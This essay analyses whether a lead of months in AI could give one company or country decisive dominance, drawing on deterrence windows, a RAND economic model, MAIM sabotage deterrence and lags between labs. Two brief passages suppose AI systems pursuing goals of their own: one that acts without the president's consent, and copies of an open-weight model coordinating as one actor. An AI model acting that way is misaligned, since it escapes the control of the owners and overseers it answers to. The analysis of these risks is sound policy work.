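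window = months until the rival notices + months it needs to respond − months the leader needs to prepare

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite network takes 36 months to build, and that the rival notices after six months and needs 12 more to build decoys. The rival is ready 18 months before the network is finished, so there is no window. Now suppose the leader instead uses better AI to search the satellite images and intercepted messages it already has. If this takes two months to prepare and the rival still needs 18 months to notice and respond, the window lasts 16 months.

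Winter-Levy similarly points out that rivals can see someone building missile defences or filling the ocean with sensors, but might not know that an intelligence agency has got much better at analysing its own data. A sudden gain of this kind is the most plausible way for a lead of months to weaken deterrence.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

A lead might also become decisive through wealth. Sytsma's model for RAND tracks four gaps between two competing blocs of countries, a leader and a follower. The leader has what he calls a decisive economic advantage if its early lead keeps growing by itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

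| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: how good the AI is | Lessons from using AI, and AI that improves AI | Copying and the spread of ideas |
| Deployment: how much work the AI does | Better technology | Imitation, full markets and a lack of hardware |
| Hardware: chips, data centres and power | Income spent on more hardware | Investment by the follower |
| Capital: other equipment and buildings | Higher income | Wear and slow investment |

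Sytsma measures each gap as the logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs, so a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment moves quickly. Writing T for the technology gap and D for the deployment gap, and leaving out the initial head start, the equations are:

yearly change in T = −f × T + l × D

yearly change in D = u × T − g × D

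Here f and g are the rates at which the two gaps fade, l is how much the leader learns from using its AI, and u is how much use of the AI increases as it gets better. The lead fades if f × g is greater than l × u, and grows if f × g is smaller. If AI improves itself strongly enough to make f negative, the lead always grows.

In one of Sytsma's examples, f and g are 0.15, l is 0.2 and u is 0.4. The gaps grow because l × u (0.08) is larger than f × g (0.0225), and they eventually double about every five years.

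The result changes if hardware is scarce. The leader then can't use more AI than its chips allow, so its lead depends on turning income into hardware. If the hardware gap fades at rate k and income widens it at rate r, the lead fades when f × (k − r) is greater than l × r. In the same example, k is 0.15 and r is 0.05, so the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.01. The lead now fades, but would eventually take about 30 years to halve.

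Slow investment in other capital delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't prevent it. At first, income reflects only 70% of the gaps in technology and deployment.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different settings. The table gives the share in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
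| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Making the head start eight times as long raised the share by less than 20 percentage points, so the strength of the feedback mattered more than the length of the lead. In about a fifth of the simulations, the lead faded however long it was.

These percentages depend on the range of growth rates Sytsma chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely economic dominance is. Sytsma drew the technology gap's own growth rate uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed that a technology lead widens by itself. Those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. A narrower range would have given much lower percentages, and nobody knows the right range.

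In the simulations, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it, although a few runs took only three years. A lead of months could start this process, but the follower would then have years to respond.

Sytsma also tested strong restrictions on the leader's research and hardware, starting when its income reached five times the follower's. These restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of cases with it. Weaker restrictions that started earlier were often more effective.

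The model covers income but not alliances or military power. North Korea has held out against a thousandfold economic advantage, ten times Sytsma's mark, so even extreme wealth wouldn't necessarily bring control over a country with nuclear weapons.

### Rivals who act first

According to a commentary from LawAI, whoever builds advanced AI first won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence stays intact, and if AI threatens deterrence, other countries will take great risks to save theirs.

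In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the second possibility to argue against a race to superintelligence. People who want the United States to race assume the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that this would require a sudden leap in military power and a way around nuclear deterrence. A rival that expected such a leap would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might decide a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project finish.

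They see only three ways for the leader to avoid an attack by its rivals. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, might not know about the project because it is secret, or might believe they can still win. A short lead makes that belief more plausible. A country five months behind has good reason to keep racing, while one that is falling years behind has less to lose by attacking. So the large gap that would make dominance possible also makes an attack more likely.

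Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors want to turn this danger into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Countries would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance through superintelligence. They could start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Unlike in nuclear deterrence, where countries threaten to retaliate after an attack, they would threaten to stop a project before anyone could use what it built.

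*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such attacks would be feasible because big data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile.

A short lead is also easier to erase through sabotage. If the leader is six months ahead, an attacker only has to delay the leader by six months for the follower to catch up, as long as the follower's work continues.

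Critics have raised several problems, which Hendrycks and Khoja try to answer:

- David Abecassis argues that AI research might speed up so suddenly that rivals would have only days or weeks to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between full automation of AI research and superintelligence.
- Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a country loses its project either way, whether it gives it up or a rival wrecks it. The threat may therefore not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push it towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection.
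- Rehman and colleagues also worry that poor intelligence could lead to a needless attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes with any race to superintelligence, and that inspections would reduce it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten the projects only with missiles, a situation that would be dangerously unstable.

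MAIM looks most practical when takeoff is slow enough for rivals to watch, but then the leader would probably struggle to gain dominance even without the threat of sabotage. The threat would matter most in a very fast takeoff, when rivals might find out too late to carry it out.

### If AI speeds up every step

People who think a short lead could be decisive reply that each estimate of how long it takes to build satellites, test weapons or find submarines assumes engineers of roughly human ability. Hendrycks and Khoja say the greatest advantage of superintelligence would be the ability to develop and field new weapons faster than everyone else, rather than any particular weapon.

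How much this helps depends on whether AI speeds up every step or only research. Suppose a new weapon normally takes 24 months to design, 24 to build, and 12 to test and bring into service. If AI makes only the design work 20 times as fast, the total falls from 60 months to about 37. If it makes every step ten times as fast, the total falls to six. A rival that notices after six months and needs another 12 to respond would be ready 19 months before the weapon in the first case, but a year after it in the second.

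Building a chip factory, for example, is a hard step to shorten. It takes two and a half to six and a half years, according to the figures Sytsma uses. A tenfold speed-up would cut this to between three and eight months, but machines would probably have to do most of the construction as well as the planning. Cyberattacks and better analysis of intelligence already collected need far less building, so a leader with only a few months would most likely rely on those.

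Premise 4 is therefore fairly likely to hold for rivals with nuclear weapons if AI mainly speeds up research, but much less likely to hold if AI also shortens the later steps faster than those rivals can adapt.

A government would still have to trust its AI. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe this, then risk American cities on an attack that no one had been able to test. An AI system pursuing its own goals wouldn't have to persuade the president.

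## What short leads imply for one dominant actor or several

Whether a lead of months could produce one dominant power depends partly on whether we compare companies or countries. The big American labs are usually closest to one another in capability, Chinese labs are further behind, and an open-weight release gives a capability to everyone with enough chips to run it. One country can therefore have a clear lead even when the contest between companies is close.

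### One set of lags, three kinds of actor

Epoch AI's table from May 2026 shows the first model from each of these developers to score at least 150 on the ECI.

| Developer | Model | Released | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 8.0 |
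| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 |

OpenAI was the only company at this level for 3.4 months, and the United States was the only country at it for 8.4 months. A third kind of actor, anyone who wants to run a model without its maker's permission, also waited 8.4 months, because Moonshot released K2.6's weights. Customers could use GPT-5 from the first day, but OpenAI could refuse to serve them.

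Grouping companies into countries can only lengthen the leader's lead, because Google stops being a follower once it counts as part of the leading side. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we knew how long a lead had to be for dominance:

| Lead needed | Dominant company | Dominant country |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | OpenAI | United States |
| 6 months | None | United States |
| 9 months | None | None |

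In the middle row, several companies compete inside one dominant country. Sacks could therefore be right that no American company is pulling away from the others, and the United States could still be far enough ahead of China to dominate it.

The American lead at this level also depended heavily on one company. Without OpenAI, the lead would have been five months, counting from Gemini 3 Pro. Without Moonshot, China's lag would have been the same, because Alibaba passed 150 on the same day. Z.ai had come within a tenth of a point of that score two weeks earlier. Holding back one Chinese company would therefore do little to hold back China, which supports Gul's argument that China's many labs are harder to beat than any single one.

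Kimi K3 shortened the lags in July. Lambert estimated on Interconnects that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five. He described it as the gap either between open and closed models or between China and America, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. He added that the consequences would be milder if China kept equally strong models closed. Only two countries would then have the capability. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs seemed to be moving toward closed models, although Moonshot has since released the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro.

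We would have to count actors differently if AI systems had their own goals. Thousands of owners might run copies of the same open-weight model. If the copies follow their owners' aims, they are thousands of separate actors, as Grace assumed. If they share a goal of their own and can coordinate, they might be one actor, even if ownership is evenly divided. Short lags between companies provide almost no evidence about this case.

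### Amodei's two worlds

In January 2025, Amodei expected the most powerful AI to need millions of chips. He thought that by 2026 or 2027 the world would be bipolar, with two countries holding such AI, if China could get the chips, and unipolar, at least for a time, if it couldn't.

He was sure that several American companies would have the chips, so his unipolar world is unipolar only among countries, and companies could still compete fiercely in it.

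Amodei didn't assume that either world would last. In the bipolar world, where both sides have equally good AI, he thought China could direct more talent and money to military uses. That and its industrial base might give it a commanding lead in everything. In the unipolar world, the leaders' AI could help build better AI and make a temporary lead durable. He thought export controls could prevent the bipolar world because smugglers who might hide $1 billion worth of chips would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

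His forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to say which world we will get. China does have the chip shortage he wanted. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

But until the autumn of 2026, the compute shortage didn't push Chinese models far behind. A week before K3's release, SemiAnalysis called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, then came within months of the frontier with K3. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. By April 2026, two Chinese companies had passed GPT-5's score and a third had almost reached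 it.

The world of 2026 matched neither of the two Amodei described, because China had models only months behind but far fewer chips to run them on. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Even if both sides had equally good models that needed the same compute to run, the United States could then run about 11 copies for every Chinese one.

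An 11-fold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of roughly eight months to a year, using a middle estimate of how fast compute requirements fall. That advantage alone wouldn't make the lead permanent, so Amodei's case for a durable lead depends on the other part of his argument, that AI speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's.

The latest rankings fit his view better. In early December, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index, as Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are America's large models ahead again?"), pointed out. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47. (EconoTimes reported a smaller gap, of 11 to 12 points, at about the same time.)

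Part of the drop came from a new version of the index, which added harder reasoning, scientific research, real software engineering and more private tests. Qi thinks these tests are fairer and may have exposed a gap the old ones missed. He suspects that using AI to improve AI is becoming a further American advantage. That would support Amodei, but the American labs had also just released new models, which is when followers always look furthest behind.

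### Whether fast copying keeps power spread out

People who expect several powers to remain can reply that a lead matters only while others lack the capability. If rivals copy a new capability within months, but armies and businesses need years to make use of it, nearly everyone will have it before it changes the balance of power.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, defends the second half of this argument in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic had written that a government could deploy new military AI "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. If putting AI to military use took ten years, a lead of 8.4 months would be only 7% of that time.

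He also rejects Amodei's claim that China would make better use of equally capable AI. Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing, even though China has strong cloud companies. He does not think the world divides neatly into American and Chinese AI either. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model made by Moonshot.

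A reader of ChinAI objected that Ding barely considers that AI might improve very quickly. This is the main weakness in his case. Capable AI might do much of the work of putting itself to use, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory around it. Ding answers that people still have to reorganise their work. When OpenAI built a product using only AI-written code, its engineers for a while spent every Friday cleaning up bad output. This example is good evidence about the AI of early 2026 but weaker evidence about superintelligence.

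A country that copies a model also needs chips to run it. The United States and China together control 90% of computing power, according to an essay by Winter-Levy and Leicht in Foreign Affairs (2026). Open weights give every country access to a good model, but only those two can run one on an enormous scale. If scale matters most, fast copying is more likely to leave two great powers than many.

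### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Most policy arguments rest on unstated assumptions about these disputes. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) lay out the possibilities in their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain limited for a long time, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, and they recommend a different American strategy for each.

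| AI and copying | If China races | If China doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten chip controls as far as possible; work with China against loss of control | Protect the lead, go slower for safety, share access with allies |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Keep racing, but put defences first; work with China to keep the technology from rogue states and other dangerous groups | Use a brief lead to build defences and safeguards; invest in robotics |
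| Limited AI, hard to copy | Fund research and industry for the long term; keep chip controls; spread American systems | Use a comfortable lead for safety and public benefit |
| Limited AI, easy to copy | Spread American systems abroad quickly, perhaps as open models | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Sullivan and Feldman don't say which world is most likely. They want the government to choose a base case, test each policy in the other worlds, and favor policies that work in several worlds or can be reversed. They also want intelligence agencies to track how quickly others replicate new capabilities, which is what the lags measure.

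But the same lag could belong in the first row or the last, depending on how much AI improves in that time.

Countries still have a reason to race even if copying is easy. Sullivan and Feldman point out that if progress keeps compounding, arriving first could matter even more, because the first country's gains start compounding earlier. Policy choices also affect how easy copying is and whether China races. Chip controls make copying harder, and China would probably start racing at once if the United States reached superintelligence.

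Chow writes that after K3's release, Washington had to decide how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to promote American AI abroad. On this grid, tight control makes most sense when copying is hard, while promoting American models abroad matters most when copying is easy.

### How several powers could become one

The lags since 2023 are between companies that mostly work separately. If some of them worked together, one actor could gain a longer lead without any new breakthrough.

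Suppose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had equal amounts of compute and pooled it for one model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year and the follower's compute grows fourfold, tripling the leader's compute would add about 3.6 months to its lead. The three would also stop being one another's followers. At the level of GPT-5, the lead over the nearest serious foreign rival would grow from 8.4 months to about 12. (Meta would still be a domestic rival, eight months behind before the pooling.)

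This is probably an overestimate, because separate labs try different ideas and a merged lab might try fewer. Sullivan and Feldman see the same trade-off in a government project. One central project would be easier to protect from spies, but several labs might find the answer sooner. They think a single national champion would add little security if copying is easy, since rivals would soon have whatever it built.

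The United States government would need much more control over its AI companies before it could use their lead as its own. Sullivan and Feldman note that it doesn't own the leading labs or decide what they build. It could expand its use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over industry for national defence. China's government can direct investment more easily. It might also gain more from pooling the country's chips, because they are scarce and spread across dozens of labs.

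Countries can combine too. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mateusz discusses, proposes an "entente" in which democracies gain a clear advantage together, then offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for support. This alliance already exists to some extent, as Anthropic credits the American lead in chips to companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as American ones. If one of those countries left, the lead could shrink even if no American company slowed down.

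### Several powers without a stable balance

Several powers of similar strength might not be safe from one another. Mateusz considers what happens if the United States races for a decisive strategic advantage and doesn't get one. It might become strong enough to eventually win a war against China, but only with heavy losses. Or both countries might build better weapons at about the same pace and turn to displays of force and proxy wars, as in the Cold War. Either side might attack first if it feared the other was about to pull ahead.

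Frequent changes in which country leads in AI could make that fear worse. If two countries each expect to be behind for part of every year, each will regularly have a reason to use its advantage before losing it. Nuclear deterrence would discourage an attack, but the danger would return with every important model release.

Sullivan is more optimistic. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that the Biden administration had competed hard with China while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict. He thinks this approach can still work even with very powerful AI. It has worked so far between two governments with modest differences in AI, but it would be harder to apply to the many groups that can run an open-weight model. For this reason, Sullivan and Feldman put much more emphasis on defences in the worlds where they assume copying is easy.

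### A lead as time for caution

Whatever the outcome, a leader can spend its lead on caution. It might stop building more capable models while it tests the current one or looks for better ways to control it. If the follower keeps going at the leader's former pace:

remaining lead = original lead − months spent on caution

How long a leader can pause and stay ahead also depends on whether the leader is a company or a country. If OpenAI had stopped for six months at GPT-5's level, Google would have ended up 2.6 months ahead. If the other American companies had agreed not to pass OpenAI in the meantime, the United States would still have been 2.4 months ahead of China. A national rule could therefore allow a longer pause than one company could take alone without falling behind.

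Delaying a release sets a company back less than stopping research does. A company that keeps improving a model while testing it loses sales but not necessarily any of its lead. The delay helps only with dangers that begin after release, not with those from AI the company already uses internally.

If AI sped up both sides' research, the leader would have less time for caution. AI could speed up safety research too, but agreements between governments might still take months.

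Anthropic argues that close competition pushes companies to skip safety measures and makes governments reluctant to regulate, so a longer lead over China would be safer. It notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. Sacks cited K3's success to argue nearly the opposite, that America should regulate less. A country that followed his advice might keep more of its lead, but it would use little of that lead to proceed more carefully.

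Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer. He cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams keep their progress private. In that model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability but less dangerous at high ones. He also warns that tighter chip controls would make cooperation with China on safety harder.

The two countries could also slow down together, so neither would have to give up its lead. Sullivan and Feldman think such a deal would be fragile, because each side would distrust the other and could gain by breaking it. They think it might be more practical if copying is easy, since both governments would then fear the technology reaching rogue states and terrorists. But each would still need a way to check that the other had stopped.
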